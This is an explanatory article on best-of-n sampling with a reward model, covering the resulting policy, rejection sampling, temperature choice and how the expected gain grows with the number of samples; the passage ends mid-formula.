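# Best-of-n sampling with a reward model: how picking the top-scored response improves a language model, and how the gain grows with the number of samples

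## What is best-of-n sampling, and in what sense does it improve a policy?

Best-of-n sampling improves the text a language model produces without changing the model. The language model writes n responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the procedure returns the response with the highest score. Developers use it to choose the answer a user receives, and to make training examples so that a later version of the model writes something closer to the top-scored response on its first try. Because the method is simple, researchers often use it as a baseline for more elaborate kinds of training.

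### Policies and reward models

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and then one token is drawn from those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step, so for any prompt x the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses y. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect reward, such a distribution is called a policy and written π(y|x). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the prompt as the state and the response as the action, and notes that many methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem. The policy that generates the n responses is called the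 base policy, π₀.

Sampling is random, so the same prompt gives different responses on different tries, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Selection depends on this variation, but *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model's responses often differ mainly in wording, which gives selection few real alternatives.

The scores come from a reward model. People usually find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal response themselves, so developers collect comparisons: a labeler reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The reward model r(x, y) takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers typically build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons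 from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(labeler prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point means about 73%, as Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) note in *WebGPT*, a paper about an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimize the average, over all comparisons, of

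−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)),

which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. Only differences in score matter here. Adding five points to every response would leave all the predicted choices as they were, so the zero point is a matter of convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset scored zero on average.

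A reward model is fitted to many noisy judgments, and it is much more accurate on some comparisons than on others. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, found that the preferences of a helpfulness reward model matched those of labelers on 63% of held-out pairs of responses. The figure was 81% where labelers had marked one response as significantly better, and 55%, close to chance, where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, found that accuracy also dropped on pairs in which both responses scored highly. This is something of a problem for best-of-n sampling, which has to separate such pairs whenever several of the n responses are good.

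### The algorithm and the policy it creates

The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw n responses to the prompt independently from the base policy.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the others.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. For one prompt, the responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, an average of 0.425, and best-of-n returns the one that scored 0.7. Across the five prompts, the average score is 0.51 for all responses and 0.76 for the selected ones.

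None of this touches the model's weights. Still, someone who sees only prompts going in and selected responses coming out is dealing with a different policy, because the probabilities of the responses have changed. This is the best-of-n policy, πₙ. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact form. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base policy scores no higher than y, and G(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The selected response scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, and since the draws are independent this has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n draws score strictly lower leaves the probability of selecting y itself, provided that no two responses share a score:

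πₙ(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ

To apply the formula, suppose the base policy could give only Lambert's four responses to that prompt, each with probability one quarter.

| Score of response | Base policy | Best-of-2 policy | Best-of-4 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25% | 44% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Expected score | 0.425 | 0.531 | 0.624 |

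Each draw misses the top response with probability three quarters, so all four draws miss it about 32% of the time. By the formula, a response that the base policy gives zero probability keeps zero probability for every n, so best-of-n sampling can only shift probability among responses the model can already write.

### What counts as improvement

A new policy improves on an old one, in the sense used here, if its expected reward is at least as high on every prompt. Best-of-n sampling meets this condition because the first of the n draws is an ordinary response from the base policy, and the highest of the n scores cannot be lower than the first. Averaged over all possible draws, the selected response therefore scores at least as high as an ordinary response. Its expected score is strictly higher whenever n is at least two and the base policy's responses to the prompt do not all score the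 same. This is true regardless of the quality of the base policy or the shape of its score distribution. It is also true for each prompt individually, whereas a round of training could raise the average score over many prompts while lowering it on some.

The guarantee applies only to the reward model's score. If the scores were pure noise, the expected score would still rise with n, but the responses would be no better than before. Real reward models are much better than noise, but they have flaws. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. One response admitted to not knowing the answer. The other gave a fluent explanation with errors, including the wrong number of electors. The reward models strongly favored the fluent one, although the researchers considered the admission of ignorance better. If both had been among the n samples,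 best-of-n sampling would have chosen the explanation with errors over the admission. Stiennon and colleagues found a cruder flaw. On posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, their smaller reward model usually scored a human-written summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even though the forum isn't for seeking advice. When selection is strong enough to exploit such flaws, quality can stall or fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

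A gain in score also has to be set against how far the policy has moved to get it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Swapping the two policies generally gives a different number. In the example above, the divergence from the base policy is about 0.59 nats for the best-of-4 policy and ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, for a policy that always returns the top response.

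Beirami and colleagues give the standard reason for keeping the KL divergence small: a policy close to the base policy largely keeps the base policy's abilities. A policy that moves far from the base policy can also exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model without giving better answers. For both reasons, reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly maximizes expected reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence, as Liu and colleagues explain.

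### Choosing an answer and making training data

When a system runs best-of-n sampling at answering time, it must generate and score n responses to every question instead of generating just one, and the user gets the selected response. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers complained that conversations with the best-of-n models were slower, so the researchers raised their pay to compensate. But the method requires no access to the model's internals. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of algorithms that run at answering time, notes that it works even with a model available only through a company's programming interface. According to Lambert, related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

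The other use is to make training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers run the same procedure over a large set of prompts and train the model on the top-scored responses with supervised learning, as if experts had written them. This changes the model's weights, so it afterwards needs only one sample per prompt, though it only approximates the best-of-n policy. The top-scored responses can also help train the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare best-of-8 summaries with other summaries, then used the judgments to train the next reward model.

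### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Much of the literature calls both uses "rejection sampling", a name borrowed from statistics, where it means something else. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the general idea to John von Neumann in 1951. The statistical method produces samples from a target distribution p that is hard to sample directly. It requires an easier distribution q and a constant M such that p(y) never exceeds M·q(y). One draws y from q, accepts it with probability p(y)/(M·q(y)), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The accepted draws follow p exactly.

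In the analogy Lambert uses to explain the borrowing from rejection sampling, the target is the distribution of high-quality responses, the distribution that is easy to sample from is the current model, and the reward model filters the samples. The analogy is loose because best-of-n sampling specifies no target distribution in advance and keeps the highest-scoring response rather than accepting responses at random.

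*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) provides an algorithm for language models based on classical rejection sampling. Its target distribution is the base policy reweighted by exp(r/β), which is known as exponential tilting. A smaller β favors high scores more strongly. A candidate with score r is accepted with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score among the candidates. For the four responses above with β = 0.2, classical rejection sampling always accepts the response scoring 0.7, and accepts the one scoring 0.5 about 37% of the time and the one scoring 0.2 about 8% of the time. The accepted responses follow the tilted distribution, with shares of about 63%, 23%, 9% and 5%.

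These shares look similar to those of the best-of-4 policy, but no β would make the two equal. Under tilting, equal gaps in score produce equal ratios of probability when the base probabilities are equal. In the best-of-4 policy, the response scoring 0.7 is 2.7 times as likely as the one scoring 0.5, which is 4.3 times as likely as the one scoring 0.3. These ratios differ because best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores. Stiennon and colleagues list this as an advantage, since stretching or squeezing the reward scale doesn't change which response is picked.

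Usage still varies. Nakano and colleagues use the heading "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)" for selecting a response at answering time, with no further training. Lambert and *Foundations of Large Language Models* use "rejection sampling" only for fine-tuning on the selected responses and "best-of-N" when the weights stay fixed, which is the clearer convention. However, *Foundations of Large Language Models* cites Nakano and colleagues' WebGPT as an example of fine-tuning on selected outputs, probably because of that heading.

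### From re-ranking to Llama 2

Generating many candidates and using a second model to pick one is older than large language models. In 2001 Walker, Rambow and Rogati presented *SPoT*, a system that planned sentences for a computer to say. A simple randomized generator produced a potentially large list of sentence plans, and a ranker trained on human judges' feedback selected the top one. Similarly, in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, Collins and Koo used a second model to reorder an existing parser's candidate analyses of a sentence's grammatical structure. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* traces best-of-n itself to parsing research of 2005 and 2009.

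Several 2020 papers applied the idea to neural text generation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* describes Meena, a chatbot that sampled multiple replies and ranked them. Going from one sample to 20 raised its score for sensible and specific replies by about 10 percentage points, but 400 samples gave less sensible replies than 20. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* kept a pretrained language model fixed as the generator and trained a second model to reweight its samples. In *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, ranking sampled continuations produced stories that human evaluators preferred.

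Stiennon and colleagues introduced the now-standard form of best-of-n sampling, which uses a reward model trained on human comparisons. For each Reddit post, they sampled N summaries from a supervised model at temperature 0.7 and kept the one with the highest reward. They considered this a mild form of optimization that required no training, and used it mostly to supply summaries for labeling and to test how well automatic metrics held up when used to select summaries, with N as high as 2,048. A year later, it was the main method in WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues tried 4, 16 and 64 answers per question, and human judges preferred their largest model's best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. This is better evidence of improvement than any rise in reward-model score, because people judged the answers.

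Bai and colleagues used best-of-n sampling in 2022 to gather data for a general assistant, usually with 16 samples. Conversations with models using this method yielded 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness, and in a separate test, human ratings rose as the number of samples increased from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. The team used the top-scored responses for conversation and comparison, but trained models on rewards through reinforcement learning. For *Llama 2* in 2023, Meta's team instead fine-tuned the model on the top-scored responses. They sampled several responses per prompt and measured how far the best one scored above the median. They sampled only from their largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on its selected responses.

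## Why does the maximum keep rising while the median stays flat?

Meta's Llama 2 team sampled up to 100 responses per training prompt and plotted the maximum and median reward among the responses, averaged over the prompts, against the number of samples n. The maximum rose with n while the median stayed flat. The team interpreted the gap between the curves as the potential gain from rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on the best response.

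Almost any language model and reward model would produce a plot like this, because the rising maximum and steady median both follow from drawing independent samples. The shape of the plot is therefore no evidence that Llama 2 or its reward model was good. The size of the gap between the maximum and the median, in reward points, is more informative because it depends on the language model, the reward model and the sampling temperature.

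### Percentiles of the best and the middle sample

If a single response scores s or less with probability F(s), the best of n responses scores s or less with probability F(s)ⁿ. When F(s) is between 0 and 1, F(s)ⁿ shrinks as n grows, so each extra sample makes the best response more likely to beat s. If one response in ten scores above s, the chance that the best response does is 10% with one sample, 65% with 10 and 99.997% with 100.

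The calculation is simpler if we replace each response's score with its percentile, the fraction of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are negligible, a random response's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the reward distribution.

The expected percentile of the best of n responses is then n/(n + 1). If we draw one more response, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, so the new one scores below the best of the original n with probability n/(n + 1). This probability equals the expected percentile of the best response, because a response's percentile is the chance that a new response scores below it.

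The median stays flat because an extra sample is as likely to land above the base policy's median as below it. The sample median's expected percentile is therefore 1/2 for every n, and increasing n only reduces its noise. Averaging over many prompts removes most of the remaining noise, so a plot like Llama 2's can show a flat line even at small n.

| | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
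| Expected percentile of the best response | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| Median percentile of the best response | 0.500 | 0.933 | 0.993 |
| Expected percentile of the sample median | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Standard deviation of the sample median's percentile | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

(For even n, the last two rows use the midpoint of the two middle percentiles.)

The first nine extra samples raise the maximum's percentile by 41 percentage points, and the next 90 raise it by only 8. The reward can keep rising for longer, since the top few percentiles may cover a wide range of scores. The upper tail of the reward distribution determines how wide that range is and how fast the maximum grows.

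Beirami and colleagues show that the expected percentile is also a win rate, the probability that the best-of-n response beats a single response from the base policy when the reward model is the judge. They prove that this rate is at most n/(n + 1), and ties make it lower. For a base policy with four equally likely responses, each with a different score, their formula gives the best-of-4 policy a win rate of 78% instead of 80%, because the base policy's response is sometimes identical to the selected one. Even as n grows, the win rate approaches only 1 minus half the base policy's probability of giving its top-scoring response, or 87.5% in this example. The correction is tiny for most long responses, but it matters for prompts with one short, obvious answer, such as a question about the capital of France.

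### Two different medians

The flat curve in the Llama 2 plot is the median score among the n samples for a prompt. The median score of the selected response over many runs of best-of-n sampling is a different quantity, and it rises with n. The best response falls below quantile u of the score distribution with probability uⁿ. Setting uⁿ = 1/2 gives u = 2^(−1/n), which puts the median winning score at the 93.3rd percentile for 10 samples and the 99.3rd for 100.

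Selection improves the typical answer a great deal by the reward model's measure, not just in a few lucky cases. With 10 samples, half of the selected responses come from the top 7% of what the base policy writes. The median stays flat because it describes the whole pool of candidates, nearly all of which the procedure discards.

The same reasoning works for any other quantile of the best score. For example, the score that the best of n responses exceeds with 90% probability is at the 0.1^(1/n) quantile of the base policy's scores. That is 0.79 for 10 samples and 0.98 for 100, so a batch of 10 has a 90% chance of containing a response that scores higher than 79% of the base policy's responses.

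### How much of the gap is a gain?

The gap between the maximum and the median is an imperfect estimate of what training could achieve, partly because of its baseline. So far, improving a policy has meant raising its expected reward, so the maximum should be compared with the base policy's mean reward, for which the median is only a stand-in.

At n = 1 the single sample is both the maximum and the median, so both curves start at the mean. As n grows, the sample median settles at the median of the reward distribution. If the distribution is skewed, its median differs from its mean, so the median curve drifts. An extreme case is a scorer that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. If the model is right 30% of the time on a prompt, then with 100 samples the maximum is almost certainly 1 and the median almost certainly 0. The gap between them is 1, but selection has raised the expected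 score by only 0.7. On a prompt where the model is right 70% of the time, the maximum and the median are both almost certainly 1, so the gap is 0 even though selection still adds 0.3.

This probably made little difference to Llama 2's estimate. The median curve starts at the mean, and the team described it as stationary, so the mean and the median must have been close when averaged over prompts. They might not be close with another reward model, and plotting the mean takes no extra work.

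A more serious problem is that the same reward model both picks the winner and grades it. The highest of n scores is likely to overstate the response's quality. The gap between the maximum and the median therefore measures the potential gain in reward-model score, and the gain in quality can be much smaller.

An experiment with math problems shows how much smaller the actual gain can be. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow et al., 2024) tested Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the MATH benchmark, where answers are known. A single response was correct 22% of the time. At least one of 32 responses was correct 60% of the time, which is the accuracy best-of-32 would reach with a perfect checker. When a learned verifier (a second Gemma 2B model that predicts whether a response is correct) chose among the 32, accuracy was 26.8%, so selection recovered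 about 5 of the possible 38 points. Gemma 2B is weak by current standards and a better verifier would recover more, but the maximum over samples is on its own a poor guide to how much a particular scorer can improve the responses.

A model fine-tuned on the selected responses only approximates the best-of-n policy. Llama 2's curves also cover the prompts used for training, so the gain on new prompts could differ. In a rough comparison, Chow and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2B for the accuracy of its verifier-selected best-of-32 response. The trained model's single-response accuracy rose from 22% to 26%, just short of the 26.8% that the original model reached with 32 samples. They used a different training method from Llama 2's and measured accuracy instead of reward, so the result shows only that training can sometimes recover most of the gain from selection. Improvement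 can also exceed the gap between the maximum and the median, because developers can sample from the trained model and select again, as the Llama 2 team did over several rounds.

### Why the samples have to differ

Developers can also change the reward distribution itself, most simply by adjusting the temperature, T. At each token choice, the system raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If one token has a 10% chance and the only alternative has 90%, the first token's chance becomes about 16% at T = 1.3 and about 1% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the model always takes its most probable token, so all n responses are identical, the maximum reward equals the median, and choosing the top-scored response brings no improvement.

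Raising the temperature usually widens the spread of scores, but past some point it also lowers their average, as the model makes more unlikely choices and therefore more mistakes. A simple model shows how these effects trade off. Suppose temperature changes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the rewards for a prompt but not the shape of their distribution. The expected reward of the best response is then

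μ + σ · mₙ,

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a distribution of that shape with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one sample, m₁ is zero and only the average matters. As n grows, mₙ grows, and it becomes worth giving up some average quality for more spread. The best temperature for a large batch should therefore be at least as high as the best one for a single answer.

The Llama 2 team plotted the maximum reward against the number of samples at several temperatures, for a model with only supervised fine-tuning and for a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best temperature changed as training went on. For the RLHF model, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 with 10 to 100 samples. That is higher than 1, the temperature that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and much higher than the 0.7 that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. The team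 concluded that developers with limited computing power need to readjust the temperature as they update the model.

A likely reason is that training on preferences concentrates probability on fewer responses. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calculates the size of this effect for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two responses that the starting model finds equally likely. With β = 0.1, at the upper end of the range the paper describes as typical, the optimal policy gives the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but it clearly shifts probability in the same direction. Sampling at a temperature above 1 partly reverses the shift.

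Measurements show that tuned models produce less varied responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the effective number of distinct responses among 16 samples, which fell from about 3.4 for a base model to about 1.8 after the full course of training. On grade-school math it was 1.3, so 16 samples had hardly more variety in meaning than one. The samples are still independent draws, so the best of 16 still has an expected percentile close to 16/17 unless there are many ties, but a response at that percentile is little better than a typical one when all the responses are nearly the same.

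Later studies also suggest that the best temperature rises with training. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the best temperature was lowest for the pretrained model, higher after general instruction tuning and highest after tuning for the task itself. It also rose with the number of samples, though only slowly beyond 32. *B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used an algorithm to set the temperature in each of nine rounds of training a model on a selection of its own math solutions. The algorithm set it to 0.5 in the first round and mostly to 1.1 from the fifth round on. Adjusting only the temperature, instead of fixing it at 1.0, raised accuracy from 46.8% to 53.1% on grade-school problems and from 23.2% to 25.0% on harder ones.

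### When a higher temperature backfires

The Llama 2 result concerns the reward model's score, and the temperature that maximizes the score may not give the best answers. In experiments by Chow and colleagues, the best temperature rose with the number of samples when a perfect checker chose the answers. With a learned verifier, lower temperatures generally gave higher accuracy. At high temperatures, accuracy fell as the number of samples increased, apparently because the model produced more bad responses and the verifier scored some of them highly. The effect was weaker with a 9-billion-parameter model and verifier. So temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 may have been too high for Llama 2 if the goal was responses people would prefer. We can't tell from the plot, because no human judged the winning responses at each temperature.

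Raising the temperature is also a crude way to get variety, because it acts on every token separately and adds small errors throughout a response as well as new ideas. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell quickly above a temperature of 1. In their math tests, a preference-trained Mistral-7B did poorly at 1.2 in nearly every setting, although milder increases helped on hard problems with many samples. They proposed changing the training objective so that the model spreads probability more evenly over whole responses. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 samples, this beat standard preference training by 10%, and standard training with a raised temperature by 4%. On easy and medium problems, standard training at a temperature of 1 did best.

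The difference between easy and hard problems turns out to matter for theory as well. When answers are simply right or wrong and a perfect checker selects, the chance of success with k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one sample is correct. This always increases with p, so on a single question the temperature with the highest p is best for every k. The trade-off between average and spread described above does not arise, because p fixes both. Yet OpenAI's early code model Codex did best at a temperature of about 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with 100, as Jeong (2026) recounts in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*

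A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. With many samples, the model is almost certain to solve the easy ones at any reasonable temperature, so the hard ones determine which temperature is best overall. If more randomness helps on hard questions, the best temperature rises with k. In an example from Jeong with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, it rises from 0 with one or two samples to 0.67 with ten. This pattern is common but not guaranteed. In another example, where randomness helps the questions that are easier at high temperature, the best temperature falls from 1 toward 0.42.

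Different questions have different best temperatures. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) compared mixtures of temperatures with single temperatures on four models and three benchmarks, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak as temperature varied. The best possible mixture beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples, but choosing one temperature to suit the number of samples recovered most of that advantage. The tests assumed a perfect checker, so the advice to tune temperature to n applies to best-of-n sampling with a reward model only if the tuning uses answer quality rather than reward.

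None of these temperature experiments isolates diversity, because changing the temperature also changes average quality. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) separates the two by comparing sets of candidate math solutions with the same size and expected quality per solution, but different numbers of approaches to the problem. For all three models tested, best-of-n did better when the candidates covered more approaches. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, training a model to try several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could reach a correct answer with each of them.

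## How fast does the gain grow with the number of samples?

The highest-scoring of n responses has an expected percentile of about n/(n + 1) in the reward distribution. When n is large, the reward at that percentile depends almost entirely on the distribution's upper tail.

A rough rule gives the rate of growth. Among n responses, on average one scores above the level that a single response exceeds with probability 1/n. The maximum therefore lands near the score s that solves

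1 − F(s) = 1/n,

where F(s) is again the probability that a single response scores s or less. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 moves the maximum from about the top-1% mark to about the top-0.1% mark, and the gain is the distance between those marks.

### Four kinds of upper tail

If the score has a ceiling, the maximum approaches it and the gains shrink toward zero. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the maximum and the ceiling is 1/(n + 1). The gap shrinks faster if more of the scores lie near the ceiling. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which each sample is a numerical prediction and the reward is minus its squared distance from the right value, so the ceiling is zero. Best-of-n selects the nearest of the n predictions, which lies roughly 1/n from the right value, so its squared error falls as 1/n².

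If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance that a response scores more than s above the mean falls roughly like exp(−s²/2σ²). Setting this chance equal to 1/n gives a gain of about σ√(2 ln n), which keeps growing with n, but more and more slowly.

If the scores have an exponential tail, the chance that a response scores above s falls like exp(−s/b), and the highest of n scores grows like b ln n, so each doubling of n adds about 0.69b, however large n already is.

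A power-law tail is heavier still. The chance that a score exceeds s falls like s^(−α), so the highest of n scores grows like n^(1/α). Each doubling of n therefore multiplies the highest score by 2^(1/α), which is about 1.26 when α is 3.

The table compares the expected gain from selection for one example of each kind. All four distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

| Reward distribution | Growth of the maximum | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
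|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (bounded) | approaches a ceiling | 0.58 | 1.42 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Normal | √(2 ln n) | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential | ln n | 0.50 | 1.93 | 4.19 | 6.49 |
| Power law, α = 3 | n^(1/3) | 0.35 | 1.67 | 5.53 | 13.91 |

The power-law distribution gives the smallest gain with two samples, but with 1,000 samples its gain is eight times that of the uniform distribution. Testing two or four samples per prompt is therefore a poor way to predict the gain from 1,000.

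Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, sorts these cases into three classes. For almost any continuous distribution, the maximum of n draws, once shifted and rescaled to suit n, has a distribution that approaches one of three shapes as n grows. Typical bounded distributions lead to the Weibull shape, power laws to the Fréchet shape, and the normal and exponential distributions to the Gumbel shape. The class is identified by a number called the tail index, which is negative for a hard upper bound, zero for a tail that decays exponentially and positive for a power law (Zhou, 2026, *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*). *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value theory to compare the tails of correct and incorrect answers, which lets it study best-of-n accuracy without assuming a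 particular reward distribution.

Distributions in the same class can still have different growth rates. The normal and exponential distributions both have an index of zero, yet at 1,000 samples the exponential gives twice the gain. Strictly speaking, every real reward distribution also has a ceiling, because a model with a limit on response length can write only finitely many responses. The growth laws describe the gain before this ceiling starts to limit it.

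### What each doubling buys under a normal distribution

The normal distribution is the usual starting point. Here all gains are in standard deviations of the reward for a single prompt:

| n | Expected gain over one sample | √(2 ln n) | Added by doubling n | Added by multiplying n by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.39 | 1.13 |
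| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

If the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 2 points, ten samples raise the expected reward by about 3.1 points and 100 samples raise it by about 5.0. Four samples give 41% of the gain from 100 samples. A gain of two standard deviations takes about 27 samples, a gain of three takes about 440, and a gain of four takes about 18,000.

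The formula √(2 ln n) is too high at every n that developers use. It gives more than double the true gain at n = 2, and overstates it by 39% at n = 10, 21% at n = 100 and 15% at n = 1,000. The error comes from the rough expression for the normal tail, which leaves out a factor that makes high scores rarer. At n = 100, the formula gives a score 3.03 standard deviations above the mean, but only about one response in 800 scores that high.

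Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, give a standard correction, which subtracts

(ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n))

from the formula. For 100 samples this gives 2.37, the most likely value of the maximum under the Gumbel approximation. The mean is higher by 0.577/√(2 ln n), which brings it to 2.56, close to the exact 2.51. In their simulations with normal draws, the Gumbel approximation fitted well from about 32 samples on. The uncorrected formula does better on differences than on levels: it puts the gain from going from 10 samples to 100 at 0.89, against a true 0.97.

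### What real reward scores look like

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, examined the upper tail of the scores directly. They started from two partial solutions that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, had written for a problem from AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition. They sampled 5,000 completions of each and scored them with an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the top 20% followed a normal curve closely. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores had an R² (a measure of fit that is 1 when perfect) of 0.985 for one partial solution and 0.971 for the other. For the top 20% alone, R² was 0.996 and 0.999. Nine more partial solutions, from randomly chosen problems, showed the same pattern. The bulk of their scores was skewed or had several peaks,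 but the upper tail was smooth.

This is decent evidence that, on this kind of task, the gain grows roughly as it would for normally distributed scores, up to a few hundred samples. The evidence is weaker for larger n, because only about five of the 5,000 scores lie beyond the one-in-a-thousand level. An R² computed from sorted scores is also high for almost any smooth curve of about the right shape. The study covers only one small language model and mostly one reward model, and it uses completions of a fixed opening, whereas best-of-n sampling usually starts each response from scratch.

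Faria and Smith found that a single normal curve fits whole reward distributions poorly. They scored 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school math problems and consistently saw two humps, which they modeled as a mixture of two normal distributions. The pattern appeared with all three reward models. They suspect that training on pairwise preferences separates responses into a preferred and a non-preferred cluster.

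A reward distribution with two humps can still have a normal upper tail, but the gain grows differently at small n. Suppose 90% of responses score around 0 and 10% score around 5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster. Going from one sample to two adds 0.9 points to the expected maximum, and going from 8 to 16 adds 1.2, because many batches of 8 contain no response from the upper cluster. The returns shrink after that, to 0.6 points for going from 32 to 64. Faria and Smith's formula for large n accounts for this by counting only the samples from the cluster that dominates the upper tail, so 100 samples work like 10 if that cluster has a weight of 10%.

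The tail index is hard to measure. Zhou estimated it from toxicity scores for text from four open models, with one completion per prompt, so the estimates describe the tail across prompts, not among responses to the same prompt. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, a small disturbance to one model seemed to raise its index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The scoring scale also distorted the estimates. It runs from 0 to 1 and squeezes the most toxic texts together near the top, which made the tail look very heavy, with an index around 1. After Zhou stretched the scale with a logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), the estimates ranged from −0.18 to 0.00.

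Zhou also cites a 2024 study by Kwa and colleagues that found light tails in two reward models. So the gain seems unlikely to follow a power law for typical reward models. But a tail index near zero fits both exponential and normal tails, and the gains under these two differ greatly at large n.

### Predicting the large-n maximum from a small sample

If the upper tail is normal, a developer can estimate what N samples would bring after drawing only m, where m is much smaller than N. Li and colleagues do this in five steps:

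1. Draw m responses and score them.
2. Keep the top fraction α/2 of the scores. They set α, the share of the distribution they assume to be normal, to 0.2, so this is the top 10%.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the scores that remain.
4. Find the normal distribution whose own top 10% would have that mean and variance. Its mean μ and standard deviation σ describe the tail only, and need not match those of the full set of scores.
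5. Predict the expected maximum as μ + σ·E(N), where E(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, as in the table above.

The fourth step uses the fact that the top 10% of a normal distribution has a mean of μ + 1.755σ and a standard deviation of 0.411σ. Suppose the top 20 of 200 scores average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.41. Then σ is about 1.0 and μ about 1.25, and the predicted maximum for 1,000 samples is 1.25 + 3.24, or about 4.5. If the standard deviation of the 20 scores had been 0.50 by chance, the prediction would be 4.8. The calculation uses only half of the region assumed to be normal, in case there are irregularities at its edge.

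Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction error is at most

c · [√(ln N · ln(1/δ) / m) + (1 − α/2)^N],

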